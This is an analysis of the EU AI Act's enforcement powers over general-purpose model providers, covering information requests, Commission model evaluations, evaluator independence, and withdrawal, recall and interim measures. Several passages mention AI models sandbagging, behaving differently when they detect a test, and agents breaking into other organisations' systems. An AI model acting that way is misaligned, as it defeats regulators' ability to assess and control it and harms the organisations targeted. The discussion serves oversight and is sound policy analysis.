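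A provider that waits until the last day to answer could also miss the deadline because of the delivery rules. Documents need a qualified electronic signature, which has special legal status in the EU, and they count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If the Commission cannot open a file or verify its signature, it treats the document as not received, but it must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem.

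Article 14(4) covers information that a provider shares through an API in real time or near real time. The Commission decides how the sharing works and how long it lasts, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method. The regulation gives no examples, but one possibility is a continuous feed showing how often a provider's monitoring detects attempts to use its model for cyberattacks. This would give the AI Office much more information than a quarterly summary.

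It is doubtful whether the Commission can demand such a feed under Article 91 alone. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, on model evaluations and fining proceedings, and the Act has no equivalent provision for information requests. Article 91 also requires a deadline, which fits a one-off answer better than a feed that runs for months. A provider that objected would have a fair argument, at least until the Commission opened an evaluation or proceedings. The same doubt applies in theory to Article 13, but providers are unlikely to contest it because it lets them ask for more time.

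### The first requests

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The news came out two days later, and the Commission confirmed it at a press briefing on 1 September.

Virkkunen gave the fullest public description of the safety questions in an interview with Euractiv. The Commission asked how developers use cybersecurity and physical security to protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

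The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 directly covers protection against theft. The questions about outside evaluators have a less direct basis. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it, while the Code's safety and security chapter contains commitments on independent external evaluation. A signatory that gives evaluators little access therefore has to explain why under the Code. A company that did not sign can argue that its internal testing is good enough, and the Commission would have to show why it is not.

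On copyright and transparency, Virkkunen said the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already described disclosures from leading developers as vague, and Euractiv had reported that many had published only cursory information or none.

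A missing summary is probably the easiest infringement for the AI Office to prove, because it can check whether the document is on the company's website. The main defence is the transition period for older models. Judging whether a company's copyright policy is adequate is harder, because the law behind rights holders' opt-outs is still unsettled. In July 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament (2026) that the Court of Justice would rule on the underlying copyright exception in the pending case C-250/25.

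In May, Christoph had described two ways for the AI Office to begin. It could ask all signatories of the Code how they were meeting their commitments, which would make such requests routine and expose gaps early, or it could wait for a specific failure. In August it took a course somewhere between the two, writing to a large number of companies almost at once but leaving out some providers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in very close dialogue with them. Leaving them out fits the stated policy of trying dialogue first and gives providers a practical reason to answer informal questions.

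### Who received what

The Commission did not name any recipients in August or September. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, says this was because the letters were only "simple RFIs", but a blog is weak evidence of the Commission's reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a letter.

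Reports also disagree about which companies the figure of more than 30 covers. Euractiv used it only for those asked about copyright. On the same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who described a single group of that size, with companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. An AFP report of the September briefing, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), also describes one group. In October, a news agency report in Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), gave the first company names.

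| Account | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Euractiv, 26 August, interview with Virkkunen | Some developers of the "most advanced" models; separately, more than 30 companies | Safety and security for the advanced developers, copyright for the 30 |
| Borak, 26 August, Commission spokesman | More than 30 companies worldwide | Safety, security and how they train their models |
| The Star, 2 September, Commission spokesman | More than 30 companies, unnamed | Mostly safety and copyright |
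| Inside IT, 12 October, interview with Virkkunen | OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies | Risks from AI models |
| Mätzler, 2 December, representative of providers | Providers of general-purpose models | Compliance in general, with extra questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk |

These accounts can be reconciled if the Commission wrote to some 30 companies about the basic duties and added safety questions for the few with systemic-risk models. A spokesman could then fairly summarise the whole round as being about safety and copyright. Mätzler's description supports this and carries some weight because he deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers, though his firm also sells compliance services, so he has an interest in presenting the requests as demanding. He infers from the requests that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their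 models are general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

The date of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is less clear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October and connects them with incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. But according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". That is nearly the same list as in August, so perhaps she was naming two recipients of the August letters and the press mistook this for new requests. The Commission did send both companies further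 questions about the incidents, as Uuk noted in late November.

### Replies and follow-up

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. Stanciuc reported that in early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their answers and had "only sent requests for information". This corrects two earlier articles, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which said the EU was investigating the two companies. The EU was investigating them in the everyday sense, but the Commission can send information requests without opening the formal proceedings that may lead to a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that such proceedings could follow that month or in January.

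Much less is known about the other recipients. The Commission does not appear to have said how many answered on time, whether it sent any of them a second request, or what the Chinese companies told it. Replies to the safety questions will probably stay confidential, since they describe how developers guard their models. The copyright part is easier to follow from outside, because a company that had no published training summary in August can only correct that by publishing one.

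## Evaluating a model

To check a provider's written assurance that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the AI Office has to test the model. Article 92 lets it do so with its own staff or independent experts, and lets the Commission require the provider to give them access. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing two of the most capable models in September 2026, but only because their developers had agreed.

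### Two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The Board cannot block an evaluation, and the European Commission's published text of Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's opinion.

The AI Office also needs a legal ground for an evaluation. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. In practice, it has to request information first, because the Commission could hardly call a provider's information insufficient without having asked for any. A provider could contest the evaluation by arguing that its answers were complete or that a further request would have been enough.

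If the model carries systemic risk, the AI Office can instead evaluate it to investigate that risk, without first requesting information. Article 92 mentions a qualified alert from the scientific panel as the typical trigger, but the AI Office can start without one. If the model is below the compute threshold, the AI Office can use this ground only after the Commission has designated it as a model with systemic risk.

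Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory so that a provider could show that its existing documents already contained the information needed (BSA, 2026), but the Commission left it optional.

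The request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Under the Procedural Regulation, the request is a decision that the provider can clearly challenge in the EU courts, which puts it in a firmer position than the recipients of the August letters. But a challenge does not suspend the decision unless the judges order it, so the provider would normally have to give access to its model while the case was running. When the Commission published its draft of the regulation in March 2026, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that providers had no way to contest the terms before complying (PPC Land, 2026).

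### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation, in the European Commission's final text, requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. The decision may also set a minimum speed and volume, which would stop a provider from offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

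The regulation lists the possible kinds of access without explaining them. The uses below are typical ones.

| Kind of access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model large numbers of prompts and record the answers |
| Source code | Check how the filters and monitoring around the model work |
| Weights | Retrain the model to see what it can do once it no longer refuses, or study its internal workings |
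| Hosting infrastructure | Examine how the provider protects the model against theft |
| System state during an interaction | Read and change what the model is working with, such as hidden instructions or stored notes |
| Internal and employee-level access | Use versions and tools that the provider keeps for its own staff |

The Commission can ask for all the access that a provider's employees have, and more, because access "may include but is not limited to" every level available to them. For example, if a company's researchers can use a version of the model without safeguards, the Commission can ask for it too.

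Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued for deep access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Outside evaluators usually work through an API and see only the model's inputs and outputs. Uuk cited a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without the testers noticing.

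BSA wanted the Commission to drop access to weights and source code, as well as employee-level access. It argued that regulators elsewhere require strict custody of weights, that criminals and foreign states want to steal them, and that less friendly governments would cite the European precedent. It proposed controlled API access or secure testing environments instead. These concerns are serious, but the regulation refers to access to weights and does not require the provider to hand over a copy. Evaluators could work on a locked-down machine at the provider's premises. The Commission decides, but it has good reason to prefer this arrangement because it would not want to be the source of a leak.

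The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider that finds a request excessive may do better to rely on Article 78(2) of the Act, which limits the AI Office to data that is strictly necessary, as the technology trade association CCIA Europe pointed out in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission would find it hard to justify demanding the model's weights if its only doubt were about the provider's copyright policy.

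The final text doesn't settle whether this kind of access extends to hosting infrastructure that the provider doesn't own or control, which BSA asked the Commission to exclude. Providers often sell their models through cloud companies, and copies of an open-weight model may run on thousands of machines the developer doesn't know about. The question matters less for open-weight models, because the AI Office can download and run them without asking anyone.

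#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. It could also train later versions on the test questions, which would make those questions useless for the next evaluation.

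Industry groups objected to this clause. BSA said that without logs a provider cannot verify that evaluators used its source code or weights only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and that other regulators may also require them. The Article 55 objection is weaker than it looks, since the Commission could hardly fine a company for obeying the Commission's own decision. But if a model's weights leaked during an evaluation, the lack of logs would make it much harder to find out how.

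Both associations proposed compromises, such as a jointly agreed logging protocol. The words "to the extent necessary" allow for such a compromise. A provider might, for instance, log who connected and when, but not the prompts.

### Choosing the experts

Independent experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, which include technical expertise, a doctorate or equivalent experience, and independence from any AI provider. Under Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission normally finds them through a call for expressions of interest. It may keep a list of suitable applicants and appoint from it later without another selection. It can also hire experts through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The panel is the quickest source because its members have already had to meet the criteria.

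CCIA Europe objected to direct appointments from the panel because a member who had helped write a qualified alert might then test the model to check that alert. The concern is reasonable, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing members who had no part in the alert.

When it assesses independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The Commission only has to take these contracts into account, so a recent one does not automatically disqualify an expert. Each expert must make a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

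Uuk compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He noted that the draft's focus on contracts left out other ties, such as research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. But he suggested that experts should be able to come straight from an AI company until August 2028, because so few other people know how to do the work. After that, he proposed excluding anyone who had a conflict of interest with any model provider in the previous year.

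A provider can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the person does not meet the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, but it does not have to. The regulation does not pause the evaluation in the meantime. It refers to experts already "appointed", so a provider has no right to comment on a list of candidates.

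The clause on ending appointments mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, when they are in paragraph 5. A provider is unlikely to lose its right to object because of this drafting error, since paragraph 4 is about data security and the reference only makes sense if it means paragraph 5.

### From the draft to the final text

The Commission took comments on its draft until 9 April 2026 and adopted the regulation on 20 July. PPC Land and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described the draft in detail, and submissions from industry and civil society show what the draft lacked.

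| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Link between access and purpose | None, according to BSA | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Employee-level access | On the list | Still on the list, with "not limited to" added |
| Deadline | Access in a timely and effective manner | Access without undue delay and within a time limit set in the decision |
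| Expert's past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Declaration of interest | Not required, according to Uuk | Required |
| Expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission | Not a criterion | The Commission must take them into account |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal route, according to CCIA Europe | Reasoned observations |

Industry gained several procedural protections. CCIA Europe had worried that one expert might examine several competing companies and leak secrets between them, and the new criterion on earlier evaluations partly addresses this concern. CCIA Europe had also asked for a strict duty to delete data. The final text applies Article 78(2) to the experts, so they must delete data once it is no longer needed.

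However, the Commission kept nearly all of its powers of access. CCIA Europe had wanted API access to be the preferred method and any access to the model to be a last resort. BSA had wanted evaluators to be able to inspect a system's state but not modify it. The regulation includes neither change, and the wording on employee-level access became slightly broader.

Civil society secured the declaration of interest but little else on evaluations. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, match the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, and guarantee access to versions with and without safeguards. The regulation contains none of these, although its wording on employee-level access could cover the last. He had also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment, so that nobody would write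 a favourable report in the hope of a job.

### Access by agreement

EU bodies first sought access to the most capable models before the Commission had the power to demand it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and let only selected organisations use it. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, but no EU body was able to.

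Landauro's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reports that on 11 May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed OpenAI's intention to grant access to a new model, while the Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier named the AI Office and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA among the possible recipients. He would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos.

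Anthropic offered ENISA access soon afterwards, but the two sides still had to agree on security and other terms, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported in June. That month the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, so the company switched them off worldwide until the restrictions ended on 30 June.

ENISA's access became official on 10 September. "ENISA has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it," Regnier said, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from June, when Anthropic released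 Mythos 5 to selected partners.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration the agency received. This matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse the tasks that would reveal its abilities.

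Article 92 of the AI Act gives regulators the power to examine models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* mistakenly attributed that power to Article 55 and presented the tests as an early example of the Act at work. ENISA got access through an agreement with each company, and it has no role in enforcing Chapter V.

The tests also have a different purpose. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between testing whether a model is useful for a security task and evaluating the risks it poses and how well the provider has reduced them. The plan makes this distinction for a testing platform that ENISA and the Commission's research centre were to build by the end of 2026, but the distinction also fits the September tests. If ENISA found a serious danger, it could still tell the AI Office,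 which could then open an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk.

Voluntary access can be quick, as OpenAI showed, and engineers on both sides may cooperate better without lawyers involved. But the provider decides who tests which version for what purpose, and it can withdraw the access. Under Article 92, the Commission decides these things. But Article 92 would not have solved every problem with Mythos. A company facing both an American ban and a European access decision would have to break one of them. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* also doubted whether the Act covered Mythos at all while Anthropic kept it off the EU market.

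### Contracts, tools and a planned testing centre

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier publicly named model evaluations as one of the Commission's options. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the enforcement steps up to that day, which include information requests and ENISA's tests but no evaluation under Article 92. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had received only requests for information. The Commission could have begun evaluating another company's model without announcing it, since neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation requires an announcement.

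In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help for the AI Office worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission), the AI Office asked contractors to model how harm could come about, propose thresholds, and develop evaluation tools "private to the Commission". Secrecy matters because developers can train a model to do well on a public test.

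The American non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN contract, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, the group will develop benchmarks and test how far AI could help someone produce CBRN weapons. The group includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling.

These contracts alone let a contractor test only models that are on public sale, with the provider's normal filters in place and the prompts visible to the provider. To get weights or a version without safeguards, the Commission would need the provider's consent or an access decision. To have contractors carry out the evaluation on its behalf, it would also have to appoint them as independent experts. A research group that had recently been paid by AI companies to test models would have to declare this. Many of the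 best candidates have probably done such work, because the field is small.

The Commission also wants a European centre for testing models, because most of the leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. The European Commission (2026) expects this "EU evaluation capacity" to start in 2027 and to contribute to the AI Office's regulatory function. According to the action plan, it will also help model providers comply with the Act and the Code of Practice. Helping providers may conflict with helping the regulator, and if providers pay the centre for tests, the Commission will have to consider those contracts before it appoints the same people to evaluate a provider's model under Article 92.

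In June 2026, the AI Office called for participants in a workshop on the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that providers use under the Code (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The workshop did not concern the experts whom the Commission appoints. Providers choose the outside evaluators, but signatories to the Code must give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluations.

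### What a test can prove about compliance

Chapter V imposes duties on companies, but the evidence from evaluating a model is sometimes enough to show whether a company has met them. If a provider's documentation gives a low score on a test of hacking skill and the AI Office gets a much higher one under the same conditions, the documentation is probably wrong. If evaluators get past the safeguards in an afternoon using published methods, the provider will struggle to argue that they are adequate. With access to the infrastructure, evaluators can also check the company's claim about how few people can copy the weights.

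Testing a model reveals little about whether its provider has met some other duties. No test can show whether the provider assessed the risks before release or only afterwards, or whether it reported an incident on time. If a model reproduces long passages of a novel, the text was almost certainly in its training data. But this doesn't prove that the provider ignored the publisher's opt-out, because it may have found the passages on somebody else's website. The AI Office needs records to answer such questions, so a request under Article 91 is the better tool.

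Article 55 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a dangerous ability is not in itself an infringement. The provider of a model that can plan a cyberattack may comply fully if it discovered this ability and restricted access accordingly. Failing to test a model properly may break the law even if the model is harmless. Evaluators can measure a model's abilities and test its safeguards, but the Commission must judge whether the provider did enough, and a court may disagree.

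A bad result is also stronger evidence than a good one. If evaluators try 3,000 times to get instructions for a weapon and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million similar attempts by users would succeed about 1,000 times. This limit assumes that the evaluators' attempts resemble those of real attackers, and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test, a possibility that Uuk gave as a reason for longer evaluations.

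An evaluation's result applies only to the version and safeguards that the evaluators tested, and providers change both often. It is unclear whether the Commission would need a new decision to test an updated model. Under its guidelines, later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the Commission could argue that the original decision still covers them. A provider would answer that the decision had to state its purpose and reasons, and that these concerned the older version.

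## Corrective measures, market restriction, withdrawal and recall

When the Commission finds a problem with a general-purpose AI model, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to fix the problem or take the model off the EU market. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had made such a request.

### Three kinds of measure

In the European Commission's published text, Article 93(1) has three points, and the Commission may use each of them "where necessary and appropriate".

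Point (a) lets the Commission ask any provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties. It could ask a company to publish a missing training summary, complete its technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission does not have to evaluate the model first. If a developer that received a letter in August still has no training summary on its website, a request under point (a) is the obvious next step.

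Under point (b), the Commission can require measures to reduce systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra would not count, because the agency ran them by agreement with the developers. Point (b) does not require an infringement, so a provider that has met all its obligations under Article 55 may still have to add safeguards because of what the evaluators found.

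Under point (c), the Commission can ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The wording of this point does not require an evaluation, an infringement or systemic risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, limits these requests to "serious cases", a phrase that does not appear in Article 93. That limit is still a good prediction of how the Commission will behave, since EU measures must be proportionate and a court would probably annul a recall over an incomplete document. Withdrawal would be easier to justify if the provider had no EU representative, published nothing and ignored every letter.

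### The gap around Article 55

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider admitted, in reply to an information request, that 400 employees could copy the weights of its most capable model, its cybersecurity would probably be inadequate under Article 55. But the Commission could not ask for tighter controls under point (a), and it could not use point (b) until it had evaluated the model. As worded, point (c) would allow it to ask the provider to withdraw the model immediately.

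The legislators may have wanted the Commission to test a model before telling its developer how to make it safer. This would explain the omission for safeguards, but it is a weaker explanation for late incident reports, which testing the model would not reveal.

The Commission has other ways to get the provider to tighten the controls. It can fine the provider for breaking Article 55, and the prospect of a fine may be enough. It can carry out an evaluation that includes the provider's infrastructure, or accept a binding commitment from the provider. It could also use point (c) to request a restriction that lasts until the provider fixes the problem.

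A provider would object that this last approach makes the evaluation requirement in point (b) meaningless. The Commission would answer that point (c) contains no such requirement and expressly allows withdrawal, which is more severe than a temporary restriction. The text better supports the Commission, but judges might still ask why it had not evaluated the model first.

### What makes a request binding

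Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, whether it is seeking a missing document or the recall of a model. Commentators do not always use that verb. Cornelißen describes Article 93 as a power to order measures, while WSGR Data Advisor writes that the AI Office may "require" corrective measures but "request" a withdrawal.

A request for measures under Article 93 is binding because Article 101(1)(c) allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. At the maximum rate of 3%, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million.

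The Commission cannot switch off a model, though, and Article 93 gives it no power over the cloud companies, app stores and repositories that distribute models. A provider willing to pay fines could in theory keep selling. Other EU digital laws deal with this through periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. Uuk pointed out that the AI Act and the draft Procedural Regulation both mentioned such payments without setting the grounds, procedure or maximum. The final regulation still doesn't set them.

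Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission must therefore state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it takes the measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

Article 93 does not specify that a request takes the form of a decision, whereas the Procedural Regulation does so for access to a model. The provider can probably challenge a request in court anyway because of the risk of a fine, as with an information request. It would have about two months to do so, and a company that lets a decision become final usually can't challenge it later, when it is fined.

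### Commitments that become binding

The Act allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, and Cornelißen expects it to do so as a rule. If, during the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

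For example, a provider might offer to restrict its model's hacking-related abilities to customers with verified identities, and to send the AI Office monthly figures on attempted misuse. Once the Commission had adopted its decision, the provider could no longer drop the identity checks, even if a competitor did without them. In return, the provider would avoid a request for harsher measures, and the Commission would not have to prove that the provider had broken the law.

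The commitment procedure covers only systemic risk, so a provider cannot use it to settle a dispute about its copyright policy or training summary. The provider must offer the commitment during a structured dialogue, so an assurance given in a technical compliance dialogue doesn't become binding. But the Commission can accept commitments without evaluating the model first, which makes them a practical way to address the gap around Article 55.

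Christoph compares commitments under Article 93 with EU competition law, under which companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding of infringement. He thinks the mechanism could be powerful if the AI Office uses it early and openly, but that accepting vague assurances would show providers that the office wanted to avoid confrontation. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and let third parties comment before it accepts them. Article 93 doesn't require this, so outside researchers and downstream companies might learn what a provider had promised only after the decision, if at all.

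#### If the provider breaks them

In a competition case, a company that breaks a binding commitment risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover for the breach alone. The AI Act is less clear on whether a breach can be fined, because Article 101(1)(c) refers to measures "requested" under Article 93, while the provider offered its commitment voluntarily. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the commitment into an obligation under the Act. The provider would reply that the legislators could have listed broken commitments among the grounds for a fine but did not.

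The Procedural Regulation takes an indirect approach. Under Article 6(2) of the Commission's final text, the Commission may reopen fining proceedings that it has closed if the provider breaches a binding commitment, if the provider gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The provider would then again face a fine for the original conduct.

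This works only if the Commission had opened proceedings before it accepted the commitments. If it had not, it would have to open them for the first time, and the provider would cite the Commission's declaration that there were no further grounds for action. The Commission could reasonably answer that the declaration depended on the provider keeping its commitments. It could avoid the dispute by writing this condition into the decision.

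CCIA Europe (2026) had asked the Commission to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The final text instead introduces its list of situations with "including", so others remain possible. The list also mistakenly refers to measures requested under Article 93(3), which is about commitments. The Commission requests measures under Article 93(1).

### Interim measures

Article 93 may be too slow for an emergency, particularly if the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for specific safeguards. Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation therefore lets the Commission act faster, by adopting a decision that orders interim measures against a model provider. These measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market".

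The power has three conditions:

- The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health or safety, or on other grounds of public interest that the Act covers.
- The Commission must have made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.
- The Commission must not yet have opened the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

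The second condition makes Article 5(3) narrower than Article 93 in one way. The Commission cannot order interim measures against a dangerous model whose provider seems to have complied with the law, but it can request that the provider withdraw the model.

Uuk called the third condition arbitrary because investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time and a serious danger may appear halfway through. He asked the Commission to extend the power beyond the opening of proceedings, but it did not. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. If it opens them, on a literal reading it will lose the power to order interim measures over the same conduct, though it could still use Article 93.

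Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that interim measures can cover models already on the market. The current wording probably allows this already, because the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that runs a model for its customers supplies it every day.

#### Can an implementing act create this power?

The Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* noted that the March 2026 draft explicitly provided for them. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete the clause, arguing that the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only over AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go further than the law it implements.

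This is a serious argument because the regulation's legal basis covers only evaluations and fining proceedings. Under its first article, the regulation lays down "detailed arrangements" for both and "procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. An order to stop selling a model is hard to describe as either, especially when the Commission has not yet opened proceedings. In a 2014 judgment on the EU's job-search network EURES, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. Legislators wrote the Commission's interim powers in competition law and under the Digital Services Act into the main law.

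The Commission's best reply is an older competition case, *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court found that the Commission could order interim measures even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that without such measures, the Commission's power to take a final decision might become ineffective. The Commission could similarly argue that its existing power under Article 93 to request a permanent withdrawal would be of little use if the damage happened while it was gathering evidence. The committee of member states that reviews such acts also gave a favourable opinion, although this does not bind the judges.

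The Commission could well lose this argument. In *Camera Care*, it had no other legal means of acting quickly, whereas Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets it request a restriction without an evaluation, and the hearing rules already make an exception for urgent cases. A court might therefore conclude that the Commission does not need an implied power as well.

Uuk supported Article 5(3) as a matter of policy. He called interim measures indispensable to credible product safety law and pointed out that failures in one model can quickly affect many downstream companies and users. CCIA Europe objected that stopping a model could disrupt many applications and might be unworkable for open-source models. If the clause stayed, it wanted the Commission to show a "direct and immediate" risk and to hear the provider first. The final text contains neither requirement. Article 94 probably gives the provider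 a right to be heard anyway, but with an exception for urgency. Because Article 5(3) covers urgent cases, the provider may be heard only after the measures are imposed.

The usual procedure is more cautious, as a recent competition case shows. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to block rival AI assistants from WhatsApp (European Commission, 2026). It sent Meta a statement of objections in February 2026 and a supplementary one in April before ordering interim measures. The case concerned "serious and irreparable harm" to competition. Article 5(3) does not require the damage to be irreparable, and it sets no limit on how long a measure may last.

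It is also unclear what would happen if a provider ignored an interim order. Article 101(1)(c) allows fines for failing to comply with measures requested under Article 93, not with orders under the Procedural Regulation. The Commission may prefer to make an urgent request under Article 93(1)(c), because such a request has a firmer legal basis and a definite penalty for non-compliance.

### What withdrawal and recall would mean in practice

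Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal is a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is a measure to have a system returned to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. By contrast, the same article defines "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" for both systems and models.

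The AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, but the Commission can probably still order either for a model, since Article 93 plainly applies the words to "the model". A court would most likely borrow the definitions for systems. The Commission would still have to spell out what it wanted, because a provider could otherwise say in good faith that it had complied. It would also have to specify which versions it meant, since "the model", as its guidelines use the term, could cover several products with different names.

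| How users get the model | Withdrawal | Recall | What the provider cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or the provider's own chatbot | Stop offering it in the EU | Cut off existing EU customers | Users who disguise their location |
| Copies on other companies' machines | Stop supplying new copies | Have existing copies deleted or disabled | Companies whose contracts don't require this |
| Downloadable weights | Remove the files from repositories | Ask users to delete their copies | Nearly every copy already downloaded |

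#### A model behind an API

A model offered through an API is the easiest case because it stays on machines that the provider controls or rents. Withdrawal and recall are then nearly the same. Each answer the provider sends to a customer is arguably a new supply of the model, so a withdrawal may already require the provider to cut off existing customers.

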